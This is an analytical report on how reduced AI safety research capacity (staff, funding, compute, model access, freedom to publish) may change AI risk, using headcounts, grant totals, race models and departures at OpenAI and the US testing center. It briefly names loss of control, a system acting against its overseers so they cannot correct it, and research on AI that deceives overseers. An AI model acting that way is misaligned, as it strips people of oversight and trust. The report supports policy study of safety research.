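# Effects of reduced AI safety research capacity on the level of AI risk

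## What AI safety research capacity consists of and how much there is

AI safety research aims to find, measure or reduce the harm AI systems could do. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internal calculations why it produces its outputs) and evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work). Research capacity consists of the people, money, computing power, access to AI models and freedom to publish that this work depends on. During 2025 and 2026, some governments, companies and funders reduced at least one of these. To judge whether such cuts make AI more dangerous, we first need to know how much capacity exists and who holds it.

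The harms at issue are mostly misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system's help, such as breaking into a computer network or designing a biological weapon. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as when a system gives dangerous medical advice or deletes a company's records. Loss of control means a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it.

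The apparent size of the field depends heavily on how researchers define it. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of what AI conferences publish, counts a paper only if it deals mainly with very capable AI systems and with keeping them true to human aims, understanding their inner workings, or preventing misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. Silva chose this definition because the companies building the most capable models use it to decide which risks call for action, but criticizes it for excluding discrimination, including racial harm, which is classed separately as AI ethics. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment that Silva cites as the broader alternative, also covers systemic risks, meaning harm that spreads through society at large.

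### Who does the work

The companies that build frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) employ their own safety teams. The best-known are at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their researchers can study a model while it is still in training, months before anyone outside the company can access it.

University researchers write a large share of the papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, ranks organizations by the number of English-language safety articles their staff published between 2019 and 2024. Universities and academies hold eight of the top ten places, led by Carnegie Mellon University with 646 articles, Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Microsoft, one of the two companies in the top ten, has 326.

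Nonprofit organizations do much of the AI safety work that isn't tied to a product or a degree. One of them, FAR.AI, announced that it had secured more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025 and planned a significant expansion (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

Governments entered the field in 2023, and two of their institutes matter most here. The US center, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, with instructions to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing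 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff evaluate advanced models and develop ways to make them safer.

### Five inputs that can fail separately

The UK institute's recruitment advertising describes more than 100 technical staff, supported by funding, computing resources and priority access to leading models. Research capacity consists of these four things and the freedom to publish, and an organisation can have or lose each of them separately.

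When a safety leader leaves, an organization can lose that person's experience and standing without any change in its budget, chips or models. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged its safety and research work under a new vice president, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The US center's director, Chris Fall, left the same month after roughly three months in the job, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

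Money is the easiest input for outsiders to track. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that made mostly small grants to individuals and new organizations, gave away $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of the field's donors. A researcher who missed out on such a grant would have lacked the salary, but could still have studied the same public models and published the results.

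Computing power, meaning time on the specialized chips that train and run large models, is sometimes donated. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. If a donor withdrew such support, salaries and cash grants would stay the same, but researchers would have to drop or shrink the experiments that needed the chips.

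Research capacity also includes access to models. Safety researchers often need access that paying customers don't get, such as a model before its release, a version with the safeguards switched off, or the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. Under the Commerce Department's statement, the US center obtains developers' cooperation through voluntary agreements. If a developer left its agreement, the center would keep its staff and budget but would have no unreleased models from that company to test.

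The US center also illustrates the role of freedom to publish. By November 2026 it had stopped releasing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August, as ABC News reported. A government can still use evaluations it doesn't publish, but researchers elsewhere cannot check them or build on them. The center had also lost staff by then, so this example does not isolate the effect of ending publication.

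These inputs can only partly substitute for one another. Money can pay for researchers' time and chips, but it can't secure access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, or get an employee permission to publish. Growth in total grant funding is therefore weak evidence that capacity has grown where access or publication is the bottleneck.

### How large the field is

The field as a whole is growing. Headcount, grants and published papers all rose over the most recent periods for which counts exist. These counts are all rough, and they differ far more on the field's size than on whether it is growing.

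In September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety at organizations or teams dedicated to it, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 400. Both figures come from listing every known organization and estimating its staff from team pages, professional profiles and published work. Part of the apparent rise is due to the 2025 list being longer. Among the organizations on that list, technical staff grew by about 21% a year. This rate crudely assumes that each organization had its present size from the day it opened, which overstates staff numbers in the early years and so probably understates growth.

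The 1,100 figure is more likely too low than too high. The list includes few Chinese groups and leaves out academics who study safety at organizations that don't use the label. It counts 50 technical staff at the UK institute, whose own figure is more than 100, though recent hiring may explain some of the gap. The list also overcounts in places, since not everyone at a broad policy institute works on AI safety, but these errors look smaller.

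A newer estimate covers only companies. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough count of safety staff at leading AI developers in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, there were about 373 such staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The counts ranged from around 200 people at OpenAI to two or three at xAI.

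Olson's figure is roughly four times the 2025 headcount, which found only 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Safety teams did not quadruple in the six months between the counts, so the two probably include different jobs. A "safety" role can mean alignment research, policy, or keeping abusive content off a service, and Mentat notes that Olson's column does not define the term. There is also no earlier count by the same method, so the 3.4% does not show whether the safety share of company staff is rising or falling. The share could well be falling even as the teams grow, since OpenAI was reported within days of the column to be planning to nearly double its total workforce during 2026.

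Nobody publishes a figure for total spending. The best partial figure comes from Manifund's bulletin of November 1, 2026, which lists what 13 donors and grant programs gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. These amounts add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because a few of the funders give to one another. They also include some money for other causes, because the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, reports its AI grants together with grants for work on other global catastrophic risks.

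The 2026 total is a forecast, and parts of it are uncertain. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By November, the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it described in June. Coefficient's $1 billion is also a plan. Its public database showed about $287 million in grants for 2026 by mid-October, and three large awards that it had announced but not entered there bring the sum to roughly $527 million, more than the $409 million recorded for all of 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller donor, recommended $34 million across 88 grants in 2025 and $63 million across 115 in its main 2026 round. Funding has therefore increased substantially, even if it does not triple as the totals imply.

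These sums don't include two big items, government budgets (such as the US center's $10 million a year) and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, including the computing power those teams use. Company spending could be the largest item.

Papers are easier to count than people or money, once "safety paper" is defined. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics by their titles and abstracts. A first pass identified 3,172 possible safety papers, and a more detailed second pass confirmed 2,182. Confirmed papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. When Silva repeated the process on samples with another developer's model, the two models agreed on 98% of first-pass decisions and 85% of second-pass ones. The disagreements leave real doubt about individual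 papers and the exact total, but much less about the thirteenfold rise in share, particularly because the unconfirmed papers follow the same trend. A similar classification of abstracts also suggests a rise, with safety papers making up 8.3% of those accepted in 2026 at ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences.

The Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a much broader definition of safety than Silva. It reports about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, with growth of 312% over the period, and puts safety at about 2% of all AI research. The count comes from a classifier trained on a deliberately broad definition and run over a very large collection of scholarly work, so it includes many articles that Silva would classify as ethics or ordinary reliability. The Observatory's 2% and Silva's 6.4% are compatible because they cover different years and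 different bodies of literature, and Silva's share for 2023 was only 1.5%.

Growth has been fastest outside the United States. American organizations still lead in the Observatory's 2019–2024 data, with 11,829 articles to China's 6,772, but Chinese output rose by 365% over those years, compared with 66% for American output. The research group Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

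Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's study. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, deal mainly with tests for dangerous capabilities, AI systems that deceive their overseers, methods for controlling untrustworthy systems, or biological risk. Much of the work on these topics happens inside companies, government institutes and a few nonprofits, which publish their own reports or keep the results private. Counts of conference papers would therefore hardly change if a government closed its testing institute.

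Much of the growth in papers has also come from outside the dedicated safety organizations. Among 954 safety papers from the 2026 ICLR and ICML conferences, only about 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organization, training program or funder. Most of the rest came from researchers in the wider AI field who had taken up safety topics. Total output can therefore reach a record even as specialist bodies are cut, as happened in 2026. The US center had no permanent director and stopped publishing in the same year that donors planned to give more than ever before. The overall growth doesn't show that this loss was harmless, because a university group with a new grant does not gain the center's access to unreleased models.

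## How a cut in research could change the level of risk

Closing a testing team or ending a grant affects AI risk indirectly and with a delay. Researchers use money, computing power and access to models to produce findings, such as a method for detecting deception or a test result showing that a model can help someone design a pathogen. A finding reduces risk only if a developer or regulator acts on it, for example by retraining the model, adding a safeguard or delaying a release, and that action makes harm less likely or less severe.

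A cut in research raises the risk only if every later step in turning that research into protection would have worked. If a developer would have ignored a finding, losing that finding does no harm, however good the research was. The same is true if the safeguard would have failed, or if the danger comes from a different developer who would never have installed it. When the US center stopped publishing, only people outside the government lost the use of its new findings.

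### A formula for small cuts

Five quantities decide how much a cut matters. The formula below combines them. It is a simple piece of accounting, not a result from the research literature:

Change in risk = A × e × c × (1 − r) − s

A is the risk, in percentage points, that research could remove. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which that risk rises when research effort falls by one percent. The fraction of research cut is c, and the replaced share, r, is the part of the cut that other funders, employers, governments or AI systems make up. The risk that the lost research would have added, for instance by helping developers build more capable systems, is s.

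The elasticity e, the percentage rise in risk for each 1% cut in research effort, is the product of the elasticities at each step between research and risk. For example, if 1% less research effort means 0.8% fewer findings, 1% fewer findings means 0.5% fewer safeguards in use, and 1% fewer safeguards means 1% more risk, then e is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.4. If developers never act on findings, the 0.5 becomes zero, and so does e.

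To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the risk that research can reduce is 5 percentage points, with an elasticity of 0.4. A government cuts 30% of the research, and other funders replace half of the cut. The first part of the formula is then 5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3 percentage points. If the lost research would have added 0.1 points of risk, the net rise in risk is 0.2 points.

A cut lowers the risk when s is larger than the first part of the formula, which is 0.3 points in this example. Replacing more of the lost research does not usually make s the larger part, because s counts only research that disappears. If other funders pay for the same kind of work, they restore its dangers along with its benefits, and both parts of the formula shrink together. If they replace all of it, the risk does not change. A cut can lower the risk only if the lost work was doing more harm than good,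 or if the new work is less hazardous than the old.

The formula is linear, so it suits only small cuts. An organization that loses a tenth of its budget can drop its least promising projects. If it loses nine tenths, it has to drop its best ones too, and each further dollar lost does more damage than the one before.

### What the elasticity might be

Any value for e is currently a guess, but an economic model helps show what e depends on. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asked what share of GDP a society should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk of a single catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't at the end of a fixed period. Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible risk, so returns diminish.

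In the baseline, the risk with no spending is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Jones values a life at $10 million, similar to the figures US agencies use, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The best share is 8.3% if the starting risk is only 0.5%, 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if one future generation the size of today's population also counts.

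Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the rest, it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

These shares look too high even on Jones's own inputs, at least in the draft of March 2025. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce risk the most, return only about 40 cents each. The cause is probably a mismatch of units, because Jones counts the value of a life in years of consumption but counts spending in ten-year blocks. Justifying large spending would require a higher risk, more effective research or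 some concern for future generations, all of which are plausible and fit easily into the model.

This problem doesn't affect the elasticities, because they don't depend on how much a life is worth once the level of spending is fixed. They range from 0.06 to 0.70 across Jones's scenarios, with 0.275 in the baseline. They apply to the whole remaining risk, including the part that no spending can remove, so when they are used in the formula above, A should include that part too.

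Jones's curve also shows that the linear formula is close for small cuts but underestimates the effect of large ones. A 10% cut from baseline spending raises the risk by 0.019 percentage points on the curve and 0.018 by the formula. For a 50% cut, the curve gives 0.12 points and the formula 0.09. If spending stops altogether, the curve gives 0.33 points and the formula 0.18.

However, these elasticities apply to spending of between 6% and 30% of GDP. The AI safety grants that donors planned for 2026 come to less than 0.01% of US GDP. At 0.01%, the elasticity on Jones's baseline curve is about 0.0003, so even a deep cut would hardly change the risk, because the whole budget is so small. That estimate deserves little weight, because Jones set the curve by assuming what spending an entire year's GDP would achieve, which is a poor guide to what the first thousand or so researchers achieve. If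 a few cheap early findings prevent the most avoidable failures, the elasticity is far higher at today's level of spending.

### How competing developers respond

So far, developers have kept the same pace whatever researchers find, but in a race they may change it in response. If a technology becomes safer, a developer can use the improvement to reduce the danger or to move faster at the same level of danger.

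Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built one of the simplest models of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between zero and a maximum, and it chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success somewhere in between. The greater the enmity between the teams, the less they value a rival's success.

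A team that slightly reduces its safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Teams keep reducing safety until these two effects balance. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team's safety level equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. With a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams take no risk, while five teams settle on a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers that chance to 20%.

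Information about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same settings, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33% if each team knows its own capability, and to 42% if each also knows the other's. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include safety research in their model, but the model suggests that research would reduce risk if it found ways to take precautions without losing much speed, because teams would then gain less by skipping them. In the model, this has the same effect as a higher maximum capability. If a cut in research meant that precautions slowed teams down twice as much as they otherwise would, the chance of disaster with five teams and full enmity would rise from 60% to 80%. On this account, safety research is more valuable when teams are competing.

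The result about information depends on the best team always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a team with a lower score sometimes wins. Races in which luck matters more are usually safer, because cutting corners does less to improve a team's chance of winning. Those races are also safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because many rivals discover that they are too far apart for competing hard to be worthwhile. Published evaluations are one way for rivals to learn this. Ending publication could therefore raise the risk in some races and lower it in others, apart from the value of the findings themselves.

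Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe included safety knowledge in a model of competition. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, explains that each company in the model faces a tradeoff in which higher performance makes a system less safe. A research breakthrough makes a system with the same performance safer. But competition gives the company a reason to use the breakthrough to build a more powerful and riskier system than before. This response, called risk compensation, can cancel some or all of the safety gain.

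In some cases the total risk goes up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt both sides.

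In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, neither state deploys anything while the lead lasts. If researchers reduce that chance to just under 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the overall chance that the race ends in disaster rises sharply. Further safety improvements then lower the overall chance, because the states are already taking the riskiest option they have. Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is greater, because bitter rivals would act recklessly even without it.

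This can happen with real AI developers only if danger was holding them back. A company that already works as fast as its staff and chips allow cannot speed up when its systems become safer, so the safety gain remains. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, both said they would favor slowing down if their competitors did too. Their statements suggest that danger alone does not determine how fast they work. If competition keeps them moving fast, safer methods may not speed them up much.

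The effect of a cut also depends on the kind of research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms push a technology forward until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra chance of disaster. Research that lowers the chance of disaster would make them stop later. But the firms in the model know exactly how large the danger is, unlike real developers. Much safety research tries to find this out, and a test that reveals an unexpected danger gives a developer a reason to stop sooner. Risk compensation is therefore a much weaker argument for cutting evaluations than for cutting work on safeguards.

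Developers also have to notice a safety improvement, trust it and be free to respond. A limit on how powerful a system may be leaves no room for risk compensation, whereas a limit on how much risk a company may take still can. Even then, total risk rises only if the response is larger than the original gain in safety. Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice, because in the company model it requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule for who wins.

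*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people behaved in a simple race game, though it doesn't test risk compensation directly. In each round, participants chose a safe or an unsafe action, and unsafe choices increased their own risk of a setback. They were more likely to choose the unsafe action after their opponent had done so. If developers behave similarly, their risk-taking depends partly on what rivals do, and may respond less to improvements in safety than the models predict. However, the participants didn't face the same stakes as a company's directors.

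A more recent model, in Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives an idea of how large risk compensation could be. In it, three companies race through an 18-month period. At the start, AI can automate the engineering side of AI research, and by the end it outperforms human scientists in every field. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figure is illustrative, and the results are useful mainly for comparing cases.

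In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if AI development continued at the same speed. But the companies respond by raising the share of their computing power used to make AI more capable from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster development cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. That would make e in the accounting formula about a quarter to a third smaller. Adjusting e this way already accounts for risk compensation, so including it in s as well would count it twice.

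In Gan's model, companies become less cautious when safety research weakens. If safety research is a quarter less productive, waiting for it improves safety less, so the companies have less reason to wait. They put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 14 percentage points to 89%. About 11 of those points come from the missing safety knowledge, and the other three from the faster race. So even if competition cancels some of the benefit of new safety research, it wouldn't necessarily reduce the effect of a cut.

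However, companies would have to cut the computing power they give to safety by three quarters to lose a quarter of all safety learning. This follows from Gan's assumptions that half of the learning happens without dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns. These assumptions imply an elasticity of about 0.25, which is close to Jones's baseline figure. Both numbers come from assumptions, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

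The effect of a cut also depends on where the money goes. When a government or charity cuts safety research, it may spend the savings on something unrelated to AI, while a company may spend them on building more capable systems. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models speed and safety as competing for the same scarce resources within each firm. Shifting resources from safety to speed does harm both by reducing safety research and by accelerating capabilities, but the accounting formula captures only the loss of research.

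### Why timing matters

Safety research can prevent harm only if someone can use it before the harm happens. In the formula, c should therefore be the share of research lost out of everything that would have arrived in time. A one-year halt in all funding, followed by a full recovery, would eliminate about 5% of the research still to come if dangerous systems are 20 years away, and half of it if they are two years away.

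The delay between funding and use makes the problem worse. A method might take 18 months to develop and another six months to build into a company's training process, so money lost today would affect models that come out in two years. If the funder restored the money after a year, the method would still be a year late, and any models released in the meantime would go without it. Hiring back researchers who have moved to other jobs would add to the delay.

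More time also gives a society more chances to make up for low spending. In Jones's baseline, the best share of GDP to spend each year is 16.9% if the risk arrives in five years and 10.2% if it arrives in 20. These percentages are doubtful for the reasons above, but it makes sense that the share is lower when there is more time.

A temporary cut can do lasting harm because research builds on itself. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. By Gan's equations, if the companies stopped all dedicated safety research for the first six months and then resumed at the normal rate, the danger at every later level would be about 29% higher than without the break. If development continued at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period would rise from 75% to about 83%. Restoring the old budget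 would not undo this, so the companies would have to do extra research or slow development until the research caught up.

In the same model, even a short delay can matter a lot when AI advances quickly. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three of the 18 months, when AI is most capable and improving fastest. A finding delayed from month 15 to month 18 would come too late to reduce any of that danger.

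Safety research that arrives late can still reduce risk, because some of the danger comes from a powerful model's continued use rather than from its creation. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a new safeguard long after release, and a monitoring method that comes too late for one model may still work on the next. It is much harder to fix a model whose weights are already public, because anyone can keep using the old copy. If a disaster cannot be reversed, research that arrives afterward cannot help with it.

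How much an early cut matters also depends on how long findings stay useful. Gan assumes that everything researchers learn stays useful for making later, stronger models safe. Some methods probably won't, since a technique for reading the internal workings of today's models may fail on a different design. If most findings go out of date within a year or two, a cut made well before the dangerous period would do less damage than Gan's model implies, and a cut made just before that period would do the most damage.

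## Loss of researchers and experience

When a company closes a safety team or a grant runs out, the researchers usually find other work and take some of their knowledge with them. How much is lost depends mostly on how hard the researchers are to replace and whether they keep working on safety elsewhere.

### What leaves with a researcher

Unfinished projects are the easiest loss to measure. Between February and August 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ended 2,291 grants worth $5.08 billion. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira et al., 2026) reports that about 52% of the money had already been spent, and describes that spending as probably squandered. This seems too pessimistic, because a half-finished project can still leave data, papers and trained staff behind. But some projects produce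 nothing useful until they are complete. Stopping one halfway also wastes the money already spent, so the share of research lost can be up to twice the share of the budget cut.

Researchers also know things they never wrote down. A paper on a new way to detect deception in a model describes the version that worked. The researchers also know which earlier versions failed, which results turned out to be software bugs and what happened when they changed the test slightly. A successor can relearn all this, but it takes time. Some of the knowledge is useful only inside one group, such as who is good at what and how the group's code fits together. The economist Wei Yang Tham calls this team-specific capital in *Science, interrupted*, a study of delayed research grants. Breaking up a team destroys this capital even if every member stays in the field.

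When a senior researcher leaves, junior staff lose a supervisor who could have steered them away from dead ends. In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger measured the value of good supervision by following mathematics students at German universities, where the Nazi government had expelled many professors. A fall of one standard deviation in faculty quality caused by the expulsions, roughly the gap between a department in the top sixth and an average one, made a student 13 percentage points less likely to publish a thesis in a top journal and 10 points less likely to become a full professor.

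AI safety may be more exposed to the loss of experienced people than most fields, because it has few of them. Around half of the people working on safety in 2025 had been doing so for less than three years, judging by the headcounts for 2022 and 2025 and the growth of individual organizations.

A researcher may also have contacts inside AI companies. Someone with former colleagues at a developer can often call them to find out why a model behaved oddly or whether anyone plans to fix a flaw. These contacts matter most to an institution that has no legal power to demand answers, such as the US center.

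### Why rehiring is slow

Government agencies have the most trouble replacing people. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a report from the law and AI think tank LawAI, examined how fast the US government could bring in outside AI experts in an emergency. Even the quicker hiring procedures routinely take three to six months. Anyone who will handle classified information also needs a security clearance. A Secret clearance takes several months on average, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Only US citizens can get these clearances, which excludes a significant share of the AI experts in the country.

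Pay is another obstacle. The best-paid researchers at AI companies earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal salaries are six figures at most. Many researchers also own shares in their employer, and keeping them while working on AI for the government could be a conflict of interest. LawAI was mainly concerned with short emergency postings, and few people would sell their shares for a few months' work. For a permanent job, the shares are probably less of an obstacle, but the pay gap is probably a bigger one because it lasts for years.

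Most companies and nonprofits don't need to wait for clearances, and the big AI companies can afford almost any salary. Their difficulty is finding experienced people. If the technical side of the field keeps growing at about 21% a year, it can make up a 10% loss in headcount in about seven months. But it takes five years to train someone with five years' experience, and hiring such a person from another safety organization leaves a vacancy there.

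### Safety teams at AI companies

OpenAI has dissolved three teams with a role in safety since 2024. One was the superalignment team, which it set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote at the time that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that the company was putting products ahead of safety.

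Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on governance, told Fortune in August 2024 that, by his estimate, about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of AI at or above human level, and only about 16 remained.

In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that matches people at most tasks. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI, partly to publish more freely. OpenAI also created a mission alignment team in September 2024 and closed it in February 2026. This closure probably had little effect on research, because the team had only six or seven members and mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist and moved the others elsewhere in the company.

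Most of the well-known people who left kept working on AI risk. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead alignment research. Brundage founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. John Schulman, who had taken over alignment work at OpenAI after Leike, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 but left after about six months for Thinking Machines Lab, a general AI company. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build AI far more capable than people, so it is hard to judge whether his move helped or hurt safety research.

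Researchers also moved in both directions between OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, went to Anthropic in January. In February, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its work on severe risks from its models. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned the same month and planned to study poetry. Of these three departures, only Sharma's was clearly a loss to the field.

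These cases may be better than the typical outcome, because reporters follow team leaders much more closely than junior staff, who have fewer job offers. Even a researcher who moves to another safety job usually has to keep the old employer's secrets, loses access to its unreleased models and needs time to learn a new system. The old employer's models may also become less safe, even if the field as a whole loses nothing. OpenAI does seem to have rebuilt its safety staff, since Olson counted around 200 there in 2026, although some of them may not do research.

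### Dismissals and turnover at the US center

In February 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses the US center, was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its program to support chip manufacturing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The plan targeted employees on probation, which typically covers the first year of a federal job. Most of the center's staff were on probation because the center was new, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). The center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier and later took a job at Anthropic.

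Many commentators expected the center to collapse. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, treated the 497 employees slated for dismissal as about 500 AI experts, more than twice the number of people who earned AI doctorates in 2022. But many of the 497 administered chip subsidies, and most kept their jobs, at least at first. On March 3, NIST dismissed 73 people, about 15% of the number planned. Of the 73, 42 worked in the chip offices and none were technical staff, according to Axios' *DOGE cuts NIST staff* (2025). Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same totals. Neither outlet gives a separate figure for the center, but if no technical staff were dismissed, its researchers kept their jobs in that round.

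NIST kept shrinking afterward. It has lost 17% of its staff since January 2025, compared with about 10% for the federal civilian workforce, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The agency had roughly 3,400 employees before the cuts (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*), so the 73 dismissals account for only about two of those 17 percentage points. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 AI specialists in 2024, but by late 2025 a number of them had resigned or accepted the administration's offer to leave, according to LawAI. The US center itself had slightly over 20 staff in November 2025.

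The center then lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, who had worked on superalignment at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, took over in April. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI director Chris Fall stepping down*, citing the Washington Post, adds that the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports instead that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process.

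On any of these accounts, Burns had no time to build up work that the center could lose. But the center missed out on a director with recent experience, and presumably contacts, at two of the leading AI companies. If the White House removed Burns because of his time at Anthropic, the lasting damage could be larger, because his removal might discourage applications from people at Anthropic, one of the main employers of safety researchers.

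Chris Fall replaced Burns the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took on the job in addition to his own and still held both in November, ABC News reported.

Transformer reports that in July, despite this turnover at the top, the center was still testing models and doing research, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, which could cause a bigger loss of experience. Three senior people are a large part of such a small group. If they keep directing the tests, the center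 may lose little and could even gain influence. If they become full-time policy advisers, it loses some of the people best able to train its newer staff.

### Evidence from other sciences

The best measurements of what happens when researchers leave come from natural experiments in older sciences. In a natural experiment, an event outside the investigators' control affects some people and not others, which lets economists compare the two groups.

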